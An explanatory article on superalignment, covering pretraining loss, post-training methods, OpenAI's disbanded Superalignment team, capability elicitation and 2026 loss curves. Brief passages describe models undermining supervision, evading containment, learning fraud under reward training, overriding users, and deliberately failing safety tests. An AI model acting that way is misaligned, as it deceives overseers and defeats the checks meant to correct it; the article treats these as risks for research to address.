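# Superalignment: post-training very large base models and aligning systems stronger than their supervisors

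## What superalignment means

Superalignment is the problem of getting AI systems that are more capable than their human supervisors to do what people intend. The word entered general use in July 2023, when OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, set up a research team with that name. The team lasted ten months, but the term is still in use. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey of the large models behind current AI products, lists superalignment among the field's prominent long-term challenges.

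Developers first train a language model to predict text, which is how it acquires most of its knowledge. They then train it further to make it useful and safe, and much of that training relies on people who can tell good work from bad. Once a system produces work that its supervisors cannot judge, their approval is no longer a reliable sign that the system is doing what they want.

### Pretraining and its loss

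A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In pretraining, developers run an enormous body of text through the model and adjust its internal numbers so that it gives a higher probability to each token that comes next in the text. The resulting model, before any further training, is called a base model.

Pretraining loss, also called log-perplexity, measures how well a base model predicts. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". One gives the model the first three words and looks up the probability it assigned to "chocolate". One does the same for every other token to be predicted, takes the negative natural logarithm of each probability, and averages the results. For N tokens:

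loss = −(1/N) × [ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N]

Suppose a passage has three tokens to predict, and the model gave them probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.8. The negative logarithms are 0.693, 1.386 and 0.223, which add up to 2.303, so the loss is their average, about 0.77. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, here about 2.15, which means that the model was on average as uncertain as if it had been choosing among 2.15 equally likely tokens. A perfect predictor would have a loss of 0 and a perplexity of 1. Very low probabilities raise the loss sharply. A single token given a probability of 0.01 would add 4.6 to the sum, twice as much as these three tokens combined. Researchers measure loss and perplexity on text that they kept out of training, since a model could otherwise score well by memorizing.

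Prediction is equivalent to compression. An ideal code uses −log₂ p bits for a token of probability p, so the three tokens above take 1, 2 and about 0.32 bits, and a better predictor produces a shorter file. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, relies on this equivalence in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), where he argues that most other techniques in modern AI harness an intelligence that comes from training a compressor on a very large body of data.

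The number has limits as a measure of a finished system. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that it covers only pretraining, and that scores vary with the training data and the tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens. This makes two developers' figures hard to compare. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, also notes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that the number covers only pretraining, though he values loss for forecasting how strong a model will be when pretraining ends. OpenAI and Anthropic both published their loss curves in late 2026. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, found that loss in OpenAI's data had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than in 2022–2025.

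### The stages of post-training

A base model continues text, so it may follow a question with an answer or with more questions, as in an exam paper. In the *Superalignment* chapter of his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, Leopold Aschenbrenner, who worked with OpenAI's Superalignment team, recalls that base models had plenty of raw ability but usually returned something like a garbled piece of the internet. Post-training is all the training that comes after pretraining. *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training* (Lambert, 2026) traces the term to OpenAI, which first used it prominently when it released GPT-4 in 2023. Lambert divides post-training into three methods.

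Supervised fine-tuning usually comes first. People write examples of good answers, or developers generate them with another model, and the base model trains on them much as it trained on ordinary text. This stage teaches the model to respond to a request instead of continuing it, and gives its answers a consistent form.

In the next stage, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare several answers to the same request and mark the best one. Developers train a second model, the reward model, on these comparisons to predict which answers people will prefer. They then train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. This method uses people's judgements of tone, helpfulness or harm, which are easier to make than writing a good answer. Developers also use RLHF, among other methods, to train the model to refuse certain requests, such as requests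 for instructions for a biological weapon.

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces the human judge with a program. The model attempts a mathematics problem or a coding task many times, the program checks each final answer or runs the code, and training reinforces the attempts that passed. Recent models gained much of their skill at long reasoning this way. RLVR works even when no person could have solved the problem, as long as a program can test for success.

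The order is a convention, and developers have departed from it. By Lambert's account, OpenAI's InstructGPT set the pattern in 2022 with demonstrations, then a reward model, then reinforcement learning. The 2024 generation of recipes, which includes those for the open models Llama 3 and Tülu 3, had more stages and included RLVR. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek trained a preliminary version of its R1 model by reinforcement learning directly on the base model, without demonstrations. In 2026 recipes, developers train several specialist models and distil them into one. Lambert also shows an estimate by the research firm SemiAnalysis that post-training grew from 5% of Anthropic's and OpenAI's combined computing in early 2024 to 55% in late 2026.

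Reinforcement learning teaches a model ability and conduct together. Kaplan says it includes training models both to solve science problems and to be helpful, honest and harmless assistants. Safety post-training is the part aimed at conduct. Superalignment becomes a practical question at this stage because a program can test whether code runs far more easily than whether an answer was honest.

### OpenAI's programme, 2023–2024

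Jan Leike, then OpenAI's head of alignment, and Ilya Sutskever, its cofounder and chief scientist, announced the Superalignment team on 5 July 2023 in OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment*. They asked, "How do we ensure AI systems much smarter than humans follow human intent?" They argued that current techniques such as RLHF will not scale to superintelligence because they rely on people's ability to supervise AI, and people will not be able to reliably supervise systems much smarter than themselves. They added in a footnote that two other assumptions might fail: that models will generalize favourably once in use, and that they cannot detect and undermine supervision during training.

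The authors chose superintelligence over artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system roughly as able as a person in every area, to aim at the harder target. They gave themselves four years, a deadline Leike put at mid-2027 in AXRP's interview *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023). A solution had to include evidence and arguments that would convince the machine learning and safety communities. OpenAI promised to devote 20% of the computing power it had already secured to the problem over the four years.

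The team did not propose to align a superintelligence directly. It planned to build an automated alignment researcher of roughly human level and then to run it on vast amounts of computing power, so that AI would do most of the remaining research. Aligning that first researcher required a training method, a way to validate the result, and a stress test:

- For training, other AI systems would help people evaluate difficult work, and the team would study how a model extends what it learns from supervised tasks to tasks that nobody can supervise.
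- For validation, the team would automate the search for problematic behaviour and for problematic structures inside the model.
- For the stress test, it would deliberately train misaligned models and confirm that its methods caught the worst kinds of misalignment.

In *OpenAI Launches Superalignment Taskforce*, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz welcomed the money and the focus but doubted that the plan made the hard parts of the problem any easier. Experiments with automated researchers came only later. In December 2023 the team published *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, in which small models supervised larger ones as a stand-in for people supervising a superhuman system.

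OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024. Sutskever and Leike left within days of each other, and the company told the roughly 25 remaining members that it was moving them elsewhere. According to Axios' *OpenAI's long-term safety team disbands* (2024), OpenAI described this as integrating the work more closely with its research teams, a process that had begun weeks earlier. Leike wrote publicly that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. Sam Altman, the chief executive, and Greg Brockman, the president, thanked him and replied that safety work had to keep pace with each new model and put more weight on testing models under development.

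Half a dozen people familiar with the superalignment team told Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, that the team never came close to getting 20% and that executives routinely turned down its requests for more. They spoke anonymously, but Leike's public complaint supports their account, and OpenAI did not respond. One of them said nobody had settled how to count the 20%, which could have meant an equal share each year, or 1–2% for three years and the bulk in the fourth. The announcement had also pledged the computing power to the problem rather than to the team, and expected several teams to contribute. These ambiguities make it hard to prove that OpenAI strictly broke its promise, but they do not explain why its main effort on the problem was short of computing power in its first year. Staff kept leaving, and in August Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI governance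 researcher, told Goldman (2024), in *Exodus at OpenAI*, that nearly half of those who had once worked on long-term risks had gone.

### Competing definitions

A month after the team ended, Aschenbrenner, whom OpenAI's announcement lists as a contributor, restated the problem as how to control AI systems "(much) smarter than us". Leike and Sutskever wrote of systems much smarter than people, but Aschenbrenner's brackets also include the first systems to pull somewhat ahead. He compared supervising those systems to a bright high-school student supervising a PhD graduate, and supervising superintelligence to a first grader supervising that graduate. He also separated superalignment from the choice of values. He meant the technical problem of instilling whatever people choose, even a rule as plain as "don't lie" or "follow the law".

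Within it he also distinguished work that is *quantitatively* beyond a human reviewer from work that is *qualitatively* beyond one, a difference that later work on oversight has to account for. A million lines of code are an example of the first, because the reviewer could check any one line if someone pointed to it. Quantum mechanics is an example of the second for a physicist who knows only Newton, and pointing to a line would help him much less.

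Kim, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *Research Superalignment Should Advance Now with Alternating Competence and Conformity Optimization*, offer a formal definition. They distinguish a model's capacity from its capability. Capacity, C(A), is the information, knowledge and skill that model A has internalized, mainly through pretraining. Capability, U(A), is how well it performs on average across tasks, according to an ideal utility function U that scores both competence (carrying out instructions) and conformity (acting as it ought to). Ordinary alignment brings the model's capability close to that of a human H:

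|U(A) − U(H)| < ε, where ε is a small positive number

For a system meant to exceed people, human performance is a floor and can no longer serve as the target. Where a model's capacity is far above that of every human, the authors therefore define superalignment as the process of minimizing

| D_U[U(A), U(H)] − D_C[C(A), C(H)] |

without altering C(A). Here D_U compares the model with humans in capability and D_C compares them in capacity. If, on some common scale, a model's knowledge were 10 points ahead of any person's and its performance only 3 points ahead, the gap would be 7, and superalignment would consist in closing it.

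The formula captures the fact that a model can have knowledge of what is right and fail to act on it. But nobody has a common scale for the two measures, and the paper acknowledges that the ideal U is unattainable for superhuman tasks. It suggests approximating U through simplified test environments, extrapolation from smaller models, and expert review. Another weakness is that U combines competence and conformity in a single score. Depending on how U weighs the two, a model could close the gap by becoming a better engineer without becoming more honest. The paper does score them separately when it discusses an AI that turns on its developers, and its proposed training method alternates between them, so the flaw is more in the formula than in the paper's understanding of the danger.

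A deeper disagreement is over what a system should be aligned with. Leike and Sutskever wanted systems to follow human intent, while Kim and colleagues assume a universally beneficial utility function. A system that overrode its users for their own good would fail the first standard but might do well by the second.

*The Superalignment of Superhuman Intelligence with Large Language Models* (2024) gives a definition closer to engineering. It treats superalignment as the design of algorithms that learn at scale from noisy labels when a task is too complex for experts to annotate and the model is stronger than they are. *The Road to Artificial SuperIntelligence* (Kim, Yi and colleagues, 2024) adopts a broader definition, which includes supervising, controlling and governing superintelligent systems and so covers institutions as well as training. *Super Co-alignment of Human and AI for Sustainable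 Symbiotic Society* (2025) starts from OpenAI's question and proposes that humans and AI align with each other.

Superalignment means making a system do what people intend when it outperforms its supervisors at a task and they therefore cannot reliably tell whether its conduct is good or bad by examining it. For most purposes, these two conditions are enough to identify the problem.

### Where the neighbouring problems begin

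Ordinary alignment deals with systems whose work people can check. Those people may be careless or biased, but a more careful person could catch their mistakes, and developers can measure how often training went wrong. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Evan Hubinger of Anthropic (evhub, 2025) judged most current models pretty well aligned but remained very worried about future ones. These opinions are compatible because success on work that people can check is weak evidence about work that they can't. Some researchers nevertheless see superalignment as a continuation of ordinary alignment. The methods may carry over, but developers would no longer have known correct answers to test them against.

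Capability elicitation means getting a model to use a latent ability reliably and on request. It overlaps with superalignment, and Kim and colleagues' definition nearly merges the two. Aschenbrenner gives an example that shows the difference. Developers use reinforcement learning to train a powerful base model to run a business and make money. The model may learn to lie, hack and commit fraud, since these can be profitable. The training has succeeded as elicitation, because the model now uses its knowledge of business, but it has failed as alignment, because the owners wanted an honest company.

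Containment means limiting the damage a model could do, on the assumption that it may be misaligned. Developers restrict its network access, monitor its actions, and keep the means to shut it down. Containment is easy to confuse with alignment because OpenAI and Aschenbrenner both wrote of "controlling" superintelligence. If the monitors and restrictions were removed, an aligned system would still behave as people intend, while one that was only contained might not. Containment can give researchers more time to work on alignment, but on its own it can fail if the system finds a way around the safeguards.

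### A model that surpasses people only at mathematics

Suppose a model proves theorems that no mathematician can prove but is mediocre at everything else. Under the original wording, it falls outside superalignment because Leike and Sutskever were concerned with superintelligence. The 2024 survey by Kim and colleagues also suggests excluding it, since the survey classes programs that beat every human at chess and Go as narrow AI and reserves superintelligence for systems far ahead of humans in all tasks. Their 2025 paper is less clear. It also requires superiority in every task, but they write in a footnote that they do not distinguish narrow from general superintelligence, and their main example is a mediocre mathematician overseeing an AI that offers a novel proof of the Riemann hypothesis, then still an open problem. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) would include the model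 because it applies the term to systems that surpass humans "in certain areas".

The two conditions above give a more useful answer than a count of domains. Chess programs have long been stronger than their makers, but their makers can still supervise them because anyone who knows the rules can see who won. Similarly, in much of mathematics, a mathematician can supervise a model that is better than she is at finding proofs if it writes them in a formal language. A proof-checking program can verify every step, and she only needs to confirm that the formal statement is the theorem she asked about.

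A model that is strong only at mathematics can still produce work that a proof checker can't verify. It might write a four-hundred-page argument in ordinary prose, advise that a line of research is hopeless, or propose new definitions on which a whole theory will rest. Its supervisor may be unable to tell whether the advice is sound or whether the model is withholding a better approach. Overseeing such work is already a case of superalignment, unlike overseeing formally checked proofs. Aschenbrenner expected the problem to arrive unevenly, with systems superhuman at coding and mathematics while still behind at planning or coordination. With a mathematics-only model, the stakes are smaller than those Leike and Sutskever described, since it has little means of undermining the people who train it.

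## Capability elicitation

A base model can often do things it rarely does on request. An ability is latent if the model would show it under conditions someone could realistically arrange, such as a better prompt, more attempts or a little further training. Developers have elicited the ability once the model uses it reliably when asked. In Raschka's rough account, pretraining gives a model knowledge, post-training lets it access that knowledge, and the harness (the software that feeds the model its inputs and carries out its actions) lets it apply the knowledge.

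How much post-training draws out abilities the base model already has, rather than teaching it new ones, matters for superalignment because supervisors may be able to draw out an ability they don't have but probably can't teach it.

### Telling an elicited ability from a taught one

Calling a capability "latent" in a base model is meaningful only relative to a budget of attempts or training, because a language model gives almost any text some probability and so could have produced almost any answer. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) concede in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* that even random tokens would eventually produce a correct solution, given an astronomical number of attempts.

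The most direct test of whether a base model already had an ability is to let it try the same problem hundreds of times and see whether it ever succeeds. Researchers can also measure the probability the base model assigns to the trained model's solutions. If this is about as high as for the base model's own typical answers, training has probably changed how often the model writes such solutions more than whether it can. Researchers can also consider how much the training data could have taught. A few hundred English examples of answering questions cannot teach a model Swahili, so if it then answers questions in Swahili, the language must have come from pretraining. Finally, researchers can check whether the internal features behind the new behaviour were already present in the base model.

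### Reinforcement learning with a penalty

A standard formula shows why reinforcement learning is good at drawing out abilities. Write π(y|x) for the probability that a model gives answer y to request x, and r(x, y) for the reward. Training looks for the model π that maximizes

E[r(x, y)] − β × KL(π ‖ π_base)

The first term is the average reward of the model's answers. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of ln[π(y|x) / π_base(y|x)] over the trained model's answers. It is zero if the trained model matches the base model and grows as they move apart. The number β sets the price of moving away. The best possible model is

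π*(y|x) = π_base(y|x) × exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

where Z(x) is whatever constant makes the probabilities add up to 1. To see why, substitute π* into the objective, which then becomes β ln Z(x) − β × KL(π ‖ π*). Only the second part depends on π, and it is largest, at zero, when π equals π*.

Suppose that β is 0.2, that a correct answer earns a reward of 1 and everything else earns 0, and that the base model answers correctly once in a hundred attempts. The correct answer's weight grows by a factor of exp(1/0.2) = exp(5), or about 148, while the other weights stay the same. Its new probability is

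(0.01 × 148.4) / (0.01 × 148.4 + 0.99) ≈ 0.60

If the base model answers correctly once in a million attempts, the same calculation gives a probability of 0.00015 after training, or about one in 6,700. Training multiplied the odds by 148 in both cases, so an occasional success became the usual result, but a very rare one remained rare. An answer with a base probability of exactly zero would stay at zero.

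Real training departs from this ideal, partly because the penalty is often tiny or absent. Yue and colleagues left it out when they compared training algorithms, and set β to 0.001 when they tested its effect. At that value, the formula would make even a one-in-a-million answer almost certain. Exploration is the tighter limit in practice, because the model learns only from answers it produces. Yue and colleagues drew eight attempts per problem. At that rate, a problem that the model solves once in a hundred attempts yields a success on about 8% of visits, and one that it solves once in a million attempts yields a success every 125,000 visits. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) points out that when no attempt at a problem is correct, there is no successful reasoning to reinforce.

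Training can be more powerful than the formula suggests in other ways. Developers can run several rounds, each time using the latest model as the new reference point. Three rounds with β = 0.2 would multiply the odds by exp(15), about 3.3 million, and raise the probability of the one-in-a-million answer to 77%, if the model found that answer often enough to learn from it. Developers can also add new data, such as solutions written by people or by a stronger model. And the formula treats each request separately, whereas a model that practises on easy problems may get better at hard ones.

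### Does RLVR add abilities?

Researchers have argued since 2025 over whether reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) gives a model new abilities or only makes it use old ones more reliably. Most of the evidence relies on a measure called pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If each attempt at a problem succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success is

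1 − (1 − p)^k

If a model has a 1% chance of solving a problem on each independent attempt, its chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts is 92%. To estimate this chance for k attempts, researchers usually sample n attempts, with n at least k, count the correct ones, and calculate the probability that k attempts picked at random from the n would include a correct one.

Training can raise a model's pass@1 while lowering its pass@256. On a test of two problems, for example, a base model might solve each in 5% of attempts, while the trained model solves one in 90% of attempts and never solves the other. With one attempt per problem, the trained model scores 45% on average and the base model scores 5%. With 256 attempts per problem, the base model almost certainly solves both, while the trained model still solves only one.

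Yue and colleagues found this pattern in real models. They compared open models of 7 to 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) with versions trained by RLVR, on mathematics, coding and problems with images. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models overtook them within tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a mathematics benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model was about nine percentage points ahead at 128 attempts. On the 2024 AIME, an American school mathematics competition, the base model could solve nearly every problem that its trained version ever solved. The researchers also checked the trained model's solutions to two AIME problems and found that the base model assigned them high probability.

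Yue et al. (2025) concluded that current RLVR helps a model find solutions more efficiently but does not extend the range of problems its base model can already solve. By contrast, a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, meaning it was trained on the stronger model's written reasoning, scored clearly above its base model along the whole pass@k curve.

In the idealized formula, training raises the probability of a correct answer on every problem with an accurate reward, so the formula cannot explain why the range of problems the model can solve shrinks. The losses must come from something the formula omits, probably the effects of learning from small samples and the side effects of training on one problem on the model's answers to others. The trained model's answers are also less varied, but this is only part of the cause. When Yue and colleagues made them as random as the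 base model's, the trained model still fell behind.

In reply, *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) argues that pass@k gives credit for correct final answers reached by faulty reasoning. It proposes a stricter measure, CoT-Pass@K, which also requires the reasoning to be correct, and finds that RLVR helped on this measure at every number of attempts. The objection has some force in mathematics, where a model can guess the final answer, but Yue and colleagues had partly anticipated it. They read the base model's reasoning on 25 of the hardest problems it had solved in a set of school mathematics questions, and found at least one sound solution for 24 of them. They also saw the same crossover in coding, where it is nearly impossible to pass all the tests by guessing.

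Another reply is that the early experiments stopped too soon. In *ProRL* (2025), researchers at NVIDIA trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for more than 2,000 steps on a wide range of tasks and periodically reset the reference model, much as in the three-round example above. They reported gains even on some problems the base model had failed on every attempt. Yue and colleagues had left open whether more training would eventually take a model beyond its base model's abilities.

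The best evidence from 2026 comes from following individual problems through training. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) did this and found that a fair number of problems the model had at first failed in all 256 attempts became solvable, including some on a benchmark kept out of training. Overall pass@256 did not show the gain because even more problems that the model had at first solved went unsolved in all 256 attempts after training. Some of the apparent gains may be luck, since a model that solves a problem once in 500 attempts will fail 256 in a row about 60% of the time. But that kind of luck would not explain why overall pass@256 rose above the base model's on difficult benchmarks when training used only problems on which the model had scored zero out of eight.

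*When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) supports the same account. It tests a training method that protects problems the base model solves only occasionally, and most of the method's advantage came from preserving the model's ability to solve them. The paper argues that ordinary RLVR sharpens solutions that are already reliable, and that a mature method would treat preserving rare solutions and discovering new ones as separate tasks.

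*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) suggests how sharpening can lead to discovery. The chance of completing an argument falls exponentially with its length, because every step has to be right. If a model gets each step right 80% of the time, it will complete a fifty-step argument about once in 70,000 attempts. At 98% per step, it will succeed more than a third of the time. Training on shorter problems could produce this improvement without teaching any new kind of step, and the model could then solve a whole class of problems that it almost never solved before. By the definition above, the steps were latent in the base model, but the complete argument was not latent for any practical budget.

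Studies of models' internals also find that RLVR adds little to what the base model already has. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) identified many reasoning features that the base model already had and that training only amplified, along with 13 that were undetectable early in training and clearly active by the end. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) found that RLVR changed models' answers without reshaping how they internally represent their own arithmetic errors.

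It now seems that RLVR can sometimes take a model beyond the capabilities of its base model, though this seems to depend heavily on what pretraining has supplied. *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?* (2026) cites a theoretical result by Foster and colleagues that, in many cases, reinforcement learning succeeds only if the base model already assigns reasonable probability to the desired answers. It is harder to judge from experiments on small open models how much the leading developers' far larger training runs add.

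### GPT-4o and o3

Post-training can matter a lot at that scale. OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024 and o3, which reasons at length before answering, in April 2025. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) notes that the two models had about the same pretraining loss, but GPT-4o scored 127 on a capability scale and o3 scored 149. Lorica attributes much of the gain to reinforcement learning.

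The scale is the *Epoch Capabilities Index*, in which the research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single number. Epoch AI's own table gives slightly different scores, 128.8 for GPT-4o and 147.1 for o3, with 90% confidence intervals of roughly 124–131 and 145–149. The gap is therefore about 18 to 22 points. The best models without extended reasoning improved by 6 points a year, so even the smaller figure equals about three years of their progress.

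This comparison is imperfect. As Cotra and Denain note, OpenAI measured loss on text from its own codebase, and two models that predict code equally well may differ elsewhere. Equal loss also doesn't mean that the models share a base. AI Futures Project's *Making sense of OpenAI's models* says that OpenAI does not disclose which base model each reasoning model was built on, and that outsiders guess from prices and knowledge cutoffs. GPT-4o had also been post-trained, so the gap shows how far post-training and longer reasoning had advanced between the two releases, and excludes the capabilities that GPT-4o's post-training had already elicited from its base.

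More closely matched pairs show smaller gains. DeepSeek trained its reasoning model R1 from the same base model as DeepSeek-V3, and in Epoch AI's table R1 scores 139.7 and V3 scores 133.1. Alibaba released two versions of its Qwen3-235B model in July 2025. The one that reasons at length scored 144.8, and the one that answers directly scored 139.0. These differences of about six points are still larger than the statistical uncertainty, since the 90% intervals do not overlap in either pair. The smaller gains suggest that the step from GPT-4o to o3 included much more than a single round of reasoning training. Over a longer period, Epoch AI's scores rose from 126 for GPT-4 to 153 for GPT-5.2, almost three years later, although Mowshowitz observes that pretraining loss differed little between the two.

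### Better training or longer reasoning?

A reasoning model such as o3 differs from its predecessors in both its training and how long it reasons when used. OpenAI increased both about tenfold from its earlier reasoning models to o3. Epoch AI found that heavier reinforcement learning, more inference compute and reasoning before answering all arrived within the same few months, which makes their effects hard to separate using published scores.

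To separate the effects of reasoning training and longer reasoning, one would test a model before and after the training, with both a short and a long limit on its reasoning. Suppose the model scores 20% with the short limit and 25% with the long one before training, and 35% and 70% after. The total gain is 50 points. If one adds training first, it accounts for 15 points and longer reasoning for 35. If one adds longer reasoning first, it accounts for 5 points and training for 45. Both divisions are valid, but most of the gain comes from combining the two, because training taught the model to use the extra length.

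When OpenAI announced o1, its first reasoning model, in September 2024, it plotted the model's AIME accuracy against the compute used for reinforcement learning and the compute used for reasoning when answering. Increasing the first roughly a hundredfold raised accuracy from about a third to two-thirds, while a similar increase in the second raised it from about 20% to 80%. More reasoning had the greater effect on that test, although the model could use so much of it only because of its training.

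Longer reasoning also shifts some computation from training to use. Epoch AI estimates that reasoning techniques let a developer reach the same performance with about a tenth of the pretraining computation, but part of that saving is offset by extra computation each time someone uses the model. The gains also depend on the setting. Epoch AI found no acceleration on WeirdML V2, a benchmark that gives models five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. It suggests this may be because recent reinforcement learning had not focused on such conditions.

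### Why unelicited ability matters for safety tests

Before releasing a model, developers test whether it has dangerous abilities, such as breaking into computer systems or helping someone make a weapon. If the testers fail to draw out one of these abilities, the model will look safer than it is.

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) shows how large such an error can be. GPT-5.6 Sol had solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a longstanding open problem in mathematics, but scored poorly on ARC-AGI-3, a set of two-dimensional puzzle games. Its scores tripled when OpenAI changed two settings in the harness. One let the model keep its earlier reasoning from move to move, and the other condensed a long history so that the model could keep working. With no further training, GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels of one game in which no frontier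 model on the official leaderboard had got past the first. OpenAI had an obvious interest in a higher score, and a benchmark that compares models has good reason to give them all the same harness. A safety test, however, is meant to find out what the model could do for a determined user with the best harness available.

Success in such a test proves that a model has an ability, but failure only puts an upper limit on its success rate under the conditions tested. If a model fails 100 independent attempts, the testers can be 95% confident that its success rate is below about 3%. At a rate of 3%, another 100 attempts would have a 95% chance of producing at least one success. Where a program can recognize success, as it often can in hacking, an attacker can easily discard the failures. The model might also exceed the 3% limit with a better prompt, a better harness or more training.

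Elicitation can also improve after testing ends. Testers who examined GPT-4o in May 2024 could not have measured what OpenAI would get eleven months later from a model with similar pretraining loss. Once a developer publishes a model's weights (the internal numbers adjusted in training), anyone with enough computing power can train it further. Rules based on pretraining loss also don't account for these later improvements. According to Lorica's summary, Anthropic warns that limiting pretraining would give developers an incentive to get more out of reinforcement learning.

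Testers can reduce the error by allowing many attempts and long reasoning, by building a good harness, and by training a copy of the model on the dangerous task. This training can also overcome trained refusals. It would be less dependable against a model that failed on purpose, because reinforcement learning needs some successes to reinforce and such a model might never produce one. Testers could then train it on correct solutions written by people, but those may not exist for tasks beyond human ability.

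## Are base models improving faster than post-training?

A base model can hold abilities that its developers have not drawn out, and safety tests may miss them. This would become more worrying if pretraining added abilities faster than developers learned to direct them. The argument that it does has four steps:

1. Base models are improving quickly.
2. Each improvement brings abilities that nobody predicted.
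3. The methods for directing those abilities improve more slowly, because they depend on human judgement and on failures that developers have already seen.
4. So the distance between what a model could do and what developers can reliably make it do keeps growing.

The conclusion does not quite follow from the premises, because a better base model might also be easier to train. If it learned honest behaviour from fewer examples, for instance, progress in pretraining would improve control as well as ability. "Distance" is also ambiguous, since it could mean the share of abilities that developers cannot reliably direct or the number of them. Suppose developers can reliably direct 80 of a model's 100 abilities and 160 of its successor's 200. The share they cannot direct stays at 20%, but the number doubles from 20 to 40. The number matters more if the concern is that a single ability could be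 dangerous.

### Two companies' loss curves

In November 2026 Pachocki published the base-model losses of thirteen OpenAI models going back to GPT-3.5, measured on the same held-out set of code from the company's codebase. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). The Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 reports losses of 0.904 for GPT-4o, 0.761 for GPT-6.2 Astra and 0.732 for a model that OpenAI had not yet released, in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026).

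The drop from 0.904 to 0.761 is larger than it looks because it applies to every token. Over a 20-token line of code it adds up to 2.86, so GPT-6.2 Astra gave a typical line exp(2.86), or about 17, times the probability that GPT-4o gave it.

Cotra and Denain, who work at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, fitted two connected straight lines to the loss over time, leaving out the unreleased model. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, or 7.1 times as fast. The Swedish site Techkoll reports in *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) that METR also gives a range of roughly four to ten times, depending on how one fits the trend.

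The choice between these rates greatly affects planning. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at a loss of about 0.68–0.70. Starting from 0.732, OpenAI would reach that range in about 2.5 to 4 months at the faster rate, or 1.5 to 2.5 years at the slower one.

Kaplan replied in December with Anthropic's curve. It starts at a loss of 0.313 with Claude 1 in March 2023 and reaches 0.279 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024, where it stayed for two more releases. Mythos Preview had a loss of 0.250 in April 2026, and an internal model reached 0.225 in November. Measured between endpoints, the loss fell by about 0.020 a year up to April 2026 and 0.043 a year after that, so Anthropic's loss also fell faster in 2026, though only about twice as fast. Ending on an unreleased model makes the speedup look somewhat larger. Each company measures loss on its own code, so, as oaoage's *Anthropic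 の研究* (2026) notes, one can compare the slopes but not the levels.

The table below lists some of these losses alongside scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Anthropic tested its models in their best internal configuration and OpenAI's in their public one, so the scores may favour Claude.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
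| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 176.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| Fable 5 | 0.250 | 169.9 |
| Fable 5.2 | 0.237 | 179.4 |
| Anthropic internal model, November 2026 | 0.225 | 186.3 |

### Could the bend be an artefact?

The philosopher Toby Ord worried that the shape of OpenAI's curve came from how OpenAI measured it. Mowshowitz, who reports this, thinks it is possible but doubts it, and notes that OpenAI admits the held-out dataset is small. He also mentions a concern that the figures may not correct for a change of tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o.

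The tokenizer matters because loss is an average per token. Suppose a passage of code is 1,000 tokens under the old tokenizer and 950 under the new one. Its total loss would be 910 at GPT-4's 0.91 per token and about 859 at GPT-4o's 0.904. The true improvement would be 5.6%, but the per-token loss would fall by only 0.7%. If a change of this size went uncorrected, the figures understate progress before 2026. Correcting them would raise the earlier rate from 0.022 to roughly 0.035 a year and reduce the acceleration from seven times to about four and a half. A tokenizer change could have caused the fall in 2026 only if OpenAI changed its tokenizer again, because the fall came long after GPT-4o.

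The dataset's narrowness is a bigger problem than its small size. Every model predicted the same text, so an unlucky choice of files would shift all the scores together and distort the differences between them less. But if OpenAI's recent pretraining data contained more code resembling its own, loss would fall on this test without a matching gain elsewhere. Kaplan adds that developers can shift a model's loss through technical choices, such as how they lower the learning rate near the end of training, with little effect on the finished product. A line with a bend also has four parameters, which is a lot to estimate from at most thirteen models.

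Some evidence from outside the dataset suggests that the improvement is real. Anthropic's loss on different code also fell faster in 2026, and Pachocki associates OpenAI's major results in mathematics with a model with a loss of about 0.76. Raschka says that loss still correlates surprisingly well with how good models seem in use, even though it does not measure success at tasks.

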